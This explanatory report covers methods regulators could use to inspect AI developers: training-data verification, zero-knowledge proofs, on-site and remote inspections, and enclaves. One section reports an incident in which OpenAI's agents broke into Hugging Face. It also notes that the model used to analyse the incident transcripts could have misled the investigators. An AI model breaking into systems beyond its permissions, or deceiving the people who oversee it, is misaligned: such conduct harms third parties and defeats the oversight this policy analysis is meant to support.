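An inspector who doubts the dataset might test the model itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied whether somebody who can only query a model can tell if it was trained on a particular record. The test, called membership inference, relies on models' tendency to behave differently on data they were trained on. For a language model, the usual sign is that it predicts a text unusually well.

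This sign is weak evidence, because a model can find a text easy to predict for other reasons. A model that predicts a newspaper article very well may have trained on that article or on another newspaper's version of the same agency report, or the article may be full of stock phrases. To tell these apart, the inspector needs to know how often the test would give the same result for a model that had never seen the article. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know exactly what it trained on and retraining it without the article would cost too much.

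Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag texts or images that resemble the training data but were not in it. In their hypothetical court case, an auditor tells a judge that a company used somebody's data, and the company responds by showing that the same test also flags near-copies it never used.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three better kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string that somebody inserts into a text before publishing it. Suppose a publisher makes up 1,000 such strings, picks one at random and puts it on its website. A model that never trained on that string would have only a one in a thousand chance of predicting it more easily than the other 999. A regulator could put canaries on websites that refuse AI crawlers, to see whether developers respect the refusal. The second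 is a watermark, which works similarly but spreads a hidden pattern over more text. The third is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, which is hard to explain unless a copy was in its training data.

These methods can show that a model trained on particular data, but are much less useful for showing that it did not. A developer's filter may have removed the canary, or the model may have seen it only once and not memorised it. The publisher also has to insert canaries and watermarks before the developer collects the data, so they cannot help with a book that has been online for years.

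### Fixing the dataset in advance

A developer can make later changes to a dataset detectable by committing to it before training. The developer computes a hash of each document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The root is usually 32 bytes long, so the developer can give it to a regulator without revealing any of the data. If anyone later changes, adds or removes a document, the root computed from the dataset will no longer match the one the regulator holds.

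The developer can also prove that one document belongs to the dataset without showing the others. For a dataset of 5.8 billion items, the proof consists of about 33 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. If the tree lists the documents in order of their hashes, the developer can prove that an exact file is missing by showing the two neighbours it would have been between. A developer can easily get round this check, because adding one space to the file changes its hash.

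A commitment proves only that the dataset has not changed since the developer made the commitment. The developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a more detailed record, in which the developer logs the documents used at each training step and a commitment to the resulting weights. According to the paper, such a log does not show that the developer carried out the training correctly.

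### Retraining part of the run

An inspector can test the log by repeating some of the training. The developer saves checkpoints and commits to them. The inspector then picks a segment at random, loads the checkpoint saved at its start, trains on the data the log lists for that segment, and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at its end. The two will rarely match exactly because chips round differently, so the inspector measures the distance between them relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, and accepts a small difference.

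*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reduces this problem by controlling how different chips round numbers. An auditor who repeats the whole run can then compare hashes of the weights and find the exact step where the two runs diverge. This is more precise, but the auditor has to do as much training as the developer did.

Checking only some segments takes less work. If a developer has faked a share s of the segments, the chance of catching at least one with k random checks is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, as with random documents. If 10% are fake, 29 checks give a 95% chance. If 1% are fake, it takes 299. This works only if the developer commits to its checkpoints before it learns which segments the inspector will pick. *OVIG* (2026) also puts commitment before selection when checking companies that train models for others.

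In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an inspector could avoid retraining a model by looking at statistics from the training run, such as the size of each update. This exposed some kinds of tampering, but only retraining caught runs that a cheater had made up by copying genuine statistics. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, and checking one took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training it again, mostly because the checker did a full training run for comparison.

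*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines retraining with tests that need less computation. In this method, the developer computes a random seed from the hashes of all the training documents, and the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order, so a developer that trained on one dataset could not easily build a second, cleaner dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

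The method also uses the fact that a model, just after training on a text, predicts it better than similar texts it has not seen. This advantage then fades. The inspector takes about 1% of the documents from each segment and checks that the model's predictions of them improve at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues calculate that this adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments the inspector retrains. They observed the temporary advantage in models with up to 1 billion parameters and used GPT-2, which has 124 million, to test most ways of cheating.

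The tests caught a developer that joined two separate training runs, one that made up intermediate checkpoints, and one that claimed to have used data it had skipped, even when it skipped only 5% of a segment. Extra data was harder to find, because the inspector can't test the model's memory of a text without knowing the text. When the researchers secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of one segment, the memory test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong.

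A smaller addition could escape all the tests. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, two things regulators would most like to find. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance. The inspector also needs the data, the weights and suitable hardware. For very large models, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often until the gap between two of them is small enough for the inspector to check.

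### Signing each update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records every update instead of checking occasional checkpoints. For each update, a program running alongside training computes fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, signs them and adds them to a chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks the results. Someone with the finished record can check whether the developer used a given text.

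The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 19% longer. With 1% of updates repeated, the system was almost certain to detect secret changes to the data on the scale that earlier research had found necessary to poison a model.

Repeating a random sample of training updates would be much less likely to catch one pirated book than a stolen library of 100,000 books. An inspector who repeats 1% of updates has a 95% chance of catching a developer that tampers with about 300 of them, but only a 1% chance if the developer tampers with one. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, each update used nearly 500,000 tokens, so a whole novel could fit into a single update. The stolen library would have to be spread over many updates, so the inspector would be much more likely to repeat one that contained part of it.

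Another weakness of the system is that the signing program runs on the developer's own computers, with its keys hidden in deliberately confusing code. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract the keys or alter the program. That may be reasonable for the leaderboard of research models they also built, but a large AI company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have more money and more reason to try.

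### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that somebody carried out a computation correctly without revealing the input data, so a regulator could in principle confirm that a committed dataset produced a given model without seeing either.

To make such a proof, the developer commits to the data and weights and writes the training step as a very long list of equations. The checker then issues random challenges, and the developer has almost no chance of answering them all correctly unless the equations hold. One common technique, called sumcheck, reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds of questions. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in training, consists of many such sums.

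A proof is quick to check but slow to make. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. The developer must also account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these results take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, and the computer has to process them one layer at a time.

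The systems have nevertheless improved. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, and it handles networks with about 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Proving one step took two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps on the largest model would take about three days to prove. Pre-training takes far more steps and changes all the weights.

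*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, estimated from timings of the main parts of the computation. An auditor could use the system to measure bias or memorisation without seeing the weights. The paper calls it a proof of training, but it does not show which data the developer trained on. Treating a high score on a particular book as evidence that the developer trained on it has the same weakness as any other membership test.

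The proofs may also reveal more than a company wants. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proofs hide the data and weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design that would keep the model's architecture private and work for pre-training at the largest scale. They cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Their design would avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. Devices on the network would record the traffic between the developer's computers, so the developer could not make up a run that never happened. They expect this to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and think a working prototype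 would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token.

| Method | Largest model shown | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and retraining (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | 1.5–2.3 full training runs | Tested only on tiny models |
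| Memory tests and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion; most attacks on 124 million | About 1.3% of training, plus retraining | Misses small additions |
| Signed updates (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Depends on a program on the developer's computers |
| Proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion, one step | 2–4 minutes per step | Too slow for pre-training |
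| Proof of a model's score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 2 minutes per test | Says nothing about the training data |
| Proof of sampled pre-training steps (Peigné and colleagues) | None | Estimated 2–10% of training | Not built |

Retraining a few segments of the run on the company's own machines is probably the most realistic of these options for an inspection today. It needs no new cryptography, and large developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes. It would give a regulator good evidence of whether the company had replaced much of the dataset, but not of whether it had secretly used a few documents.

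Even with a perfect proof that the model was trained on the dataset, the inspector would still have to search the data. The proof also would not show where the data came from. If a developer had another model rewrite pirated books and trained on the results, the inspector could receive the exact training dataset and find no sentence from the originals in it.

### What the company must keep

All of these checks depend on records that the company has to make before or during training:

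| Record | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| The files as the developer used them, not just links | Search and match them after the original pages have disappeared |
| Source, licence, collection date and saved robots.txt | Check permissions and opt-outs |
| Each version of the filter code, with its thresholds | Run the filters again on a sample |
| The data mixture and its order, with random seeds | Find out what the model saw, and when |
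| Checkpoints, training code, and software and chip details | Retrain a segment |
| The model's attempts and their scores in reinforcement learning | Examine data that did not exist before training |
| Dated hashes of the data and checkpoints, held by an outsider | Detect later changes |

A checkpoint for retraining has to include the optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to calculate the next update. Without it, retraining a segment may give the wrong result even if the developer is honest.

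Checkpoints take up the most space after the data. Peigné and colleagues calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take 81 terabytes, and the optimiser state adds considerably more. Nguyen and colleagues save space by having the checker draw segments during training. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the others, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. A regulator could do this only if it knew about the training run before the run finished.

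Hashes take up very little space, but they can't replace the files. If a company keeps only hashes, it can show that a file was in its dataset when someone else provides that file, but an inspector can't search the dataset's contents for names, addresses or altered copies of a book.

The AI Act's Annex XI does not mention checkpoints, random seeds or hashes. By the time the AI Office issues a retention order, the company may already have deleted the checkpoints, and a hash the company makes after the order cannot show what the dataset contained during training.

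## What happens in an on-site inspection?

No AI Office inspection is on public record yet, so competition law is the best guide to how one would run. The European Commission has long made surprise visits to companies it suspects of fixing prices or sharing out markets, and Regulation 1/2003 gives its inspectors almost the same powers as Article 75a(4) of the AI Act. The Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024) describes these visits from arrival to departure. The AI Office does not have to follow the note, but it would have little reason to invent a new procedure.

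### Preparing the scope

A competition inspection starts with a decision that states its subject, and the inspectors may look only for material on that subject. If the European Commission defines the subject too broadly, a court can narrow it. In January 2009 the Commission inspected Nexans and Prysmian, two makers of power cables. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission dawn raids*, the decisions covered the supply of electric cables in general and mentioned high-voltage cables only as examples. In 2012 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the decisions for everything except high-voltage underwater and underground cables.

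An AI Office decision to inspect "the company's training data" could run into the same problem. A decision limited to the sources and filtering of the pictures used to train one image generator would be safer, and inspectors would also know where to look. They would need to find out beforehand who chose the data, where the files are and what the engineers call them. An inspector who searches for "pirated books" will find nothing if employees call the folder "lib3". Documents the company has already sent may contain such names, and a whistleblower would probably know them.

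### Arrival and securing the evidence

The inspectors show identification and written authorisations, and hand over a certified copy of the decision. They may explain the procedure, but they do not have to justify the decision or add to its description of the inspection's subject. The company can call its lawyers, but the inspectors don't have to wait for them before entering and choosing offices to work in. They accept only a short delay before they start reading, copying and asking questions.

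The company must preserve evidence from the moment it learns of the decision. Inspectors can have it block individual user accounts, disconnect computers from the network and turn on functions that prevent files from being erased. At Nexans, inspectors discovered on the third day that somebody had deleted the contents of an employee's hard drive after the inspection began, and recovered some of the files. In another case, two Czech companies failed to block an email account and diverted incoming messages. The European Commission's *EC welcomes General Court judgment confirming its inspection powers* (2014) reports that the court upheld their €2.5 million fine.

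Much of the deletion at an AI company is automatic. Training programs often overwrite old checkpoints, and clean-up scripts remove intermediate files, so inspectors would need to ask about both in the first hour. If a chip costs $2 an hour, halting a training run on 100,000 chips to save its files would cost $4.8 million a day. Inspectors could instead protect most of the evidence while the run continues by having the company copy the latest checkpoint and switch off the clean-up scripts.

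### Questioning engineers and searching the machines

Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, notes that the Commission can fine a company for refusing to explain facts or documents, or for giving incorrect or misleading explanations. If an employee without authority to speak for the company answers a question, the Commission sets a deadline for the company to correct or add to the answer. It then adds the correction to the record of the original answer. For example, if an engineer says the team switched off a filter in March because it removed too many books, the company's lawyers can later add context but can't remove the answer from the file.

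The inspectors may search servers, cloud services, laptops and phones. They may also search private devices that employees use for work, if they find them on the premises. Company representatives may watch but not interfere. The inspectors can use their own forensic software, which copies a drive, including any deleted files it can recover, indexes all the words on it, and searches the index for keywords.

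This software works well for laptops and mailboxes, but much less well for a dataset spread over thousands of storage machines, which inspectors would need the company's engineers to help search. Under the competition rules, the company must help by giving administrator rights and running specific commands, and must provide logs on request showing how its staff ran them. An AI inspector could write a search, watch an engineer run it and keep the log. The inspector should also check that the searched folder is the one listed in the training program's settings, in case the engineer has searched a different copy of the dataset.

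### Taking the search back to Brussels

The inspectors at Prysmian's offices in Milan had planned to stay for three days, but on the second day they announced that they would need longer. Prysmian offered to open its offices over the weekend or let the inspectors seal them until the following week. Instead, on the third day, the inspectors copied the complete hard drives of three employees to take to Brussels. They told Prysmian that they would treat any objection as non-cooperation. Prysmian gave in, but had them sign a statement that reserved its right to challenge the method.

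The copies travelled to Brussels in sealed envelopes, which officials opened about four weeks later in front of Prysmian's lawyers. They searched the copies over three working days, printed the documents that seemed relevant, and gave the lawyers a second set and a list. They sealed the room every evening and wiped the copies at the end.

Prysmian argued in court that the European Commission could copy only documents it had already found relevant, and could examine them only at the company's premises. The General Court of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Prysmian and Prysmian cavi e sistemi v Commission* (2018). The Commission's software must index a drive before searching it, and officials generally make a copy to do this, so the judges treated copying as part of the examination. They also found that Regulation 1/2003 does not require officials to finish the examination at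 the company's premises if they cannot finish it there in the planned time, provided that they give the company the same guarantees elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Prysmian's appeal in *CJEU Case C-601/18 / Judgment* (2020).

Nexans had already lost a similar appeal that July. The inspectors had spent four days at its premises and then continued for eight working days in Brussels. Vanhanen (2020) explains in *European Commission's Investigative Powers In Dawn Raids Clarified* that an inspection must begin at the company but does not have to stay there. Stibbe's *Home, but not alone* (2020) adds two conditions from the same judgment for moving an inspection. The move must make the inspection more effective or spare the company excessive disruption, and the Commission must pay any extra costs.

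The AI Office could rely on these judgments, since Article 75a also lets officials take copies in any form, but no court has yet applied them to the AI Act. A dataset's size would not always prevent copying. At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's pre-training text would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about five hours. Copying 5.8 billion images of 100 kilobytes each over the same connection would take more than five days.

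The contents are a bigger problem, because the AI Office would have to guard strangers' personal data and working models. Inspectors would therefore do better to search the bulk data on the company's machines and take away only code, logs and selected documents. If they don't finish, the Commission's note also allows the company to keep the sealed envelope in a safe place until the inspectors open it on a later, announced visit. An AI developer could keep a sealed copy of its checkpoints in the same way.

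### Listing what they take

Before the inspectors add anything to the case file, the company can review the material they have provisionally selected. It can point out confidential legal advice, sensitive personal data, or documents unrelated to the subject of the inspection. It then receives a copy of the final selection on a USB stick or similar device and signs a list of the items. The inspectors take two identical encrypted copies with them but can't take the originals. Before they leave, they wipe the equipment they used to store company data.

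Inspectors who want a single email attachment may take the whole email with its other attachments. This rule would need adapting for training data, because developers often pack many thousands of web pages into one file, and taking the whole file for one page would also take a great deal of unrelated personal data. Inspectors could instead extract the page and record the file's name and hash and the page's position in the file. They could then prove where the page came from without keeping the rest.

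The company must keep preserving evidence after the inspectors have gone. If the inspectors leave seals in place, the company must make sure nobody breaks them. The inspectors record the seals' condition when they return to remove them.

### Secure rooms in copyright cases

American copyright suits have produced a method for examining data that a company will show but not hand over. Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other writers sued OpenAI over its use of books, and in September 2024 the two sides agreed on how the writers' representatives could examine the training data. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let outsiders see this data before. A federal magistrate judge in California then adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

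The protocol provided for a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, with a computer that was not connected to the internet or any other network. A press report quoted in the online discussion *Open AI to show its work* gives the conditions. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could not bring in their own phones, cameras or computers. OpenAI could provide a computer for taking notes, and at the end of each day the authors' lawyers could copy the notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives watched. Visitors could not copy any part of the training data, including by printing it.

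Anthropic agreed to a similar room in a suit by another group of authors. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) also required the computer to contain a directory of the training data, with short descriptions of its layout and format. The directory could save an inspector days of guessing what a folder contains. If Anthropic thought part of a planned inspection was unreasonable, it had to object in writing at least three days beforehand, and the two sides then had to discuss the objection.

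A regulator could use such a room to search a dataset without becoming responsible for a copy of it. But inspectors who may take away only notes will have trouble proving what they saw. An inspector who finds a pirated novel needs at least a few pages of it, along with the file's name and hash, in case the company later disputes the finding. Officials have a good argument for this exception to the notes-only rule, because the protocols were written for opponents in a lawsuit, whereas officials are bound by professional secrecy and can be disciplined for leaks.

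Visitors also depend on the company to maintain the computer they use. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times*, which had its own suit against OpenAI, told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine provided for examining training data. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of doing this deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspaper's experts had to redo a lot of work. An inspector should therefore save search commands and results somewhere the company's staff cannot alter them.

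Courts sometimes order a company to hand over data rather than only allow inspection in a secure room. In the *New York Times* case, the court allowed the newspaper's side to examine ChatGPT's source code only in a room cut off from the internet. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a later order for OpenAI to produce a complete dataset, under a security protocol that the parties had to file under seal.

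### The investigation at OpenAI

The closest precedent at an AI company is the six-day investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to analyse the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood visited OpenAI's offices three times between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the investigation.

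OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, which a regulator inspecting the pipeline would ask about first.

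They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which are records of what the models did and how they reasoned. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators eventually used about 1,300, so the first selection contained less than a quarter of them. OpenAI may have chosen a poor search method in a hurry, but an inspector who accepts a company's first selection could easily miss most of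 the evidence, even if the company is cooperative.

The investigators negotiated wording to mark OpenAI's redactions in the published report. They state at the front that, except where the report notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." One of the marked redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the published report, while the private version has more than 100.

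Critics objected to these terms. Goyal and colleagues cite the visit, the only outside investigation of the incident, as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents. Some readers also objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. METR acknowledges that the model made errors and could have misled the investigators without their noticing, but argues that nobody could have read that much material in the time available.

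METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its researchers admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it first offered. METR still had better terms than most outside testers of AI models, who work over an ordinary connection.

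An official inspection would avoid some of these weaknesses. The regulator chooses the questions, does not need an invitation to return, and can keep material in its file even if the company insists on removing it from the public version. But the regulator would still have found the main model switched off, and would have had to order OpenAI to restore it.

### Evaluators stationed in labs

Inspectors usually visit after something has gone wrong. Proposals made in 2026, including Amodei's November plan, would instead station evaluators inside labs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an evaluator already working at OpenAI could have asked to test the main model before the company deactivated it, and would have known where the company stored the transcripts. But the evaluator might not have noticed the break-in any earlier than OpenAI, which took about a week to realise what its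 agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

A permanent evaluator could be even more useful for checking training data, because they could pick segments for later retraining before the company deleted the checkpoints. They could also watch engineers decide which sources to keep, instead of relying on a summary written months later.

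The main risk is that evaluators lose their independence. They would work next to the people they evaluate, need their help every day and perhaps hope for a job at the company, which can pay far more than a regulator. The admission by METR's researchers suggests that even six days of voluntary access can create some pressure to stay on good terms with the company, and this pressure would probably be stronger over several years. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger body of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

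Supporters can point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which pays its resident inspectors itself and normally limits each of them to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators could also have public salaries and fixed terms, and the law could bar them from joining the lab for some time after they leave. They would need the right to report to the regulator without the company's approval, which the investigators at OpenAI did not have for their public report. One drawback of rotation is that a newcomer may need months to learn how a lab's code and data fit together.

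A regulator can combine these arrangements. The evaluator in the lab could tell the regulator which records exist and when to come, while a separate team inspects the lab and decides whether the company broke the law. Outside auditors could then repeat some of the tests with less access. This would limit the damage if the evaluator had become too close to the company, but it would not help if the evaluator never reported a problem.

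### What a visit adds, and what it costs

Officials who inspect remotely see only the folders that the company has opened to them. At the company's offices, they can ask what other folders exist, examine a laptop, recover deleted files and question an engineer before the company has settled on an answer. All of this is more effective when the visit is unannounced. A visit adds much less for work such as running 100,000 test prompts, which officials can do just as well remotely.

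Visits use a lot of staff time. An inspection as long as the one at Nexans would take 64 working days before anyone had written a report, if eight officials spent four days at the company and four of them spent another eight days searching copies of its data. The team would need a lawyer and a forensic specialist, as in a competition case. It would also need people who can read training code and write searches for very large datasets, and regulators have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

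Computing power is another cost. The investigators at OpenAI used their $400,000 of credits in six days, and OpenAI raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, so they could get through the transcripts. A regulator should not accept such a gift from a company it is investigating. Sending the transcripts to another developer's model would expose the company's secrets to a competitor. The regulator could instead run a model with downloadable weights on an isolated machine at the company's offices. This model would be somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, but the company under investigation would not have made it.

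## How does remote inspection work, and what does it miss?

An inspector can connect to a company's systems in several ways, from an ordinary customer account to a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. The stronger methods better protect both sides' secrets and give the inspector better evidence that the results are genuine, but they take more preparation. Most of these methods work for both remote inspections of AI systems and evaluations of general-purpose models.

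### Connections that the company controls

The simplest method is to query the model through an API, which an inspector can start doing within hours. But the company can read every prompt, knows which account sent it, and runs the software that answers, so it could quietly give that account a more cautious model or an extra filter. To check for this, inspectors can compare the answers with those from a customer account that the company doesn't know is theirs. Authorities may obtain product samples under a cover identity, and that power probably covers such an account.

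A company can also offer an API that runs tests on a model's internals without releasing the weights. The inspector writes a test, such as a lie detector that reads one hidden layer, and the company's machines run it and return only the scores. The company would probably allow only certain operations and limit the size of the results, because an inspector who could download unlimited activations might use them to train a copy of the model.

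Documents and datasets are easier to examine through a remote desktop. The inspector sees the screen of a computer inside the company's network and controls its mouse and keyboard, but the files stay on the company's network. Like a visitor to the secure rooms in the copyright cases, the inspector can browse folders and follow up on an unexpected file name. The company can't stop a remote inspector from photographing the screen, so it may hold back its most sensitive files. The company can also record the session and learn what the inspector searched for.

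With any of these connections, the company runs the machine at the other end and could alter what it sends back.

### Sending the code to the data

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets outsiders analyse data without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a workflow in which a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

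Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a dataset contains pages from publishers who had refused AI crawlers. The company first provides a mock dataset, with invented entries in the same format as the real ones. The inspector uses it to write and test a program that counts pages from those publishers' domains. The company checks that the program won't send out whole documents, then runs it on the real dataset and returns a count for each domain.

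OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this approach with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. The trial used PySyft to examine a training dataset that was not public. Its main aim was to demonstrate the method, so it provides little evidence of how well the method finds violations.

A regulator that works this way doesn't have to store other people's personal data. But the approval step suits research better than an investigation, because a company under suspicion would learn what the inspector was looking for and could reject the program or stall. A regulator could set a deadline for the company's review and limit it to whether the program sends out more information than the two sides agreed. The program should also return the name and hash of each matching file, so the inspector can order the company to preserve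 it. Even then, the inspector can't tell whether the company ran the program on the real dataset or a cleaned copy.

### How an enclave shows what it ran

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. It can also prove to an outsider which software it is running, a process called attestation.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how remote inspection works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also computes a hash of each layer of software before that layer runs, and signs a report listing the hashes. An inspector can build the same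 software from its published source code and check that the hashes match. The inspector also sends a random number that the report must contain, so the company can't reuse an old report.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full audit around this idea:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates a new pair of keys, and issues an attestation report that contains the public key.
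3. The company checks the report, encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the tests in a sandbox, which keeps the model's code and the test code from tampering with the rest of the software.
5. The enclave releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
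6. The company can later serve the model to customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with its own signed statement.

The auditor never sees the weights or reveals the questions to the company. The regulator can check the signed statement without trusting the auditor or the company.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The Amazon enclaves they used ran on ordinary processors with little memory, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in about 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The compressed model got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. The enclave can certify that the compressed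 model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike, so a company that failed an audit like this could blame the compression.

The audit was also slow. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would need about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, which the GPU could do in about eight minutes. Those tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure covers only the switch from a GPU to an ordinary processor. By their prices, the enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times the cost of the GPU.

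### Enclaves on AI chips

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. NVIDIA's recent AI chips have built-in enclaves, and later measurements show much lower overhead than that. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described GPU enclaves as limited to one chip, and so better suited to small checks than to whole training runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since measured their performance on up to eight chips. The table also includes figures from a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

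| Source | Task | Hardware | Overhead of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Running an 8-billion-parameter model, compressed | Ordinary processor | About 120% in cost |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | Running Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | NVIDIA GPU | Under 7% for the smaller, near zero for the larger |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 or 8 GPUs | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
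| Asad and Grunseid | Training | 8 GPUs | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if enclaves seem to slow machines only a little, but their test was fair because they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They also found performance losses of 30% to 40% when the software was badly configured. An inspector with a slow connection should therefore ask how the inspected company set up its enclave before accepting it as an excuse.

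Training in an enclave takes longer because the chips have to encrypt everything they send each other. If the overhead Asad and Grunseid measured applied to Olmo 3's 47-day run, it would have added five or six days. But that run used about a thousand chips, and the measurement did not include traffic between machines.

Schnabl and colleagues also did not test whether the enclaves keep their contents secret, though they cite several attacks that broke the protection of earlier enclaves. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published another attack, called TEE.fail. Using a device that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from an Intel chip, and forged attestation reports. They could also use the stolen keys to bypass the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs.

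This attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company under investigation has if the enclave is in its own data centre. A regulator would do better to use a machine in a data centre that neither side controls, or to have officials examine and seal the machine before the test.

### Hiding the tests from the company

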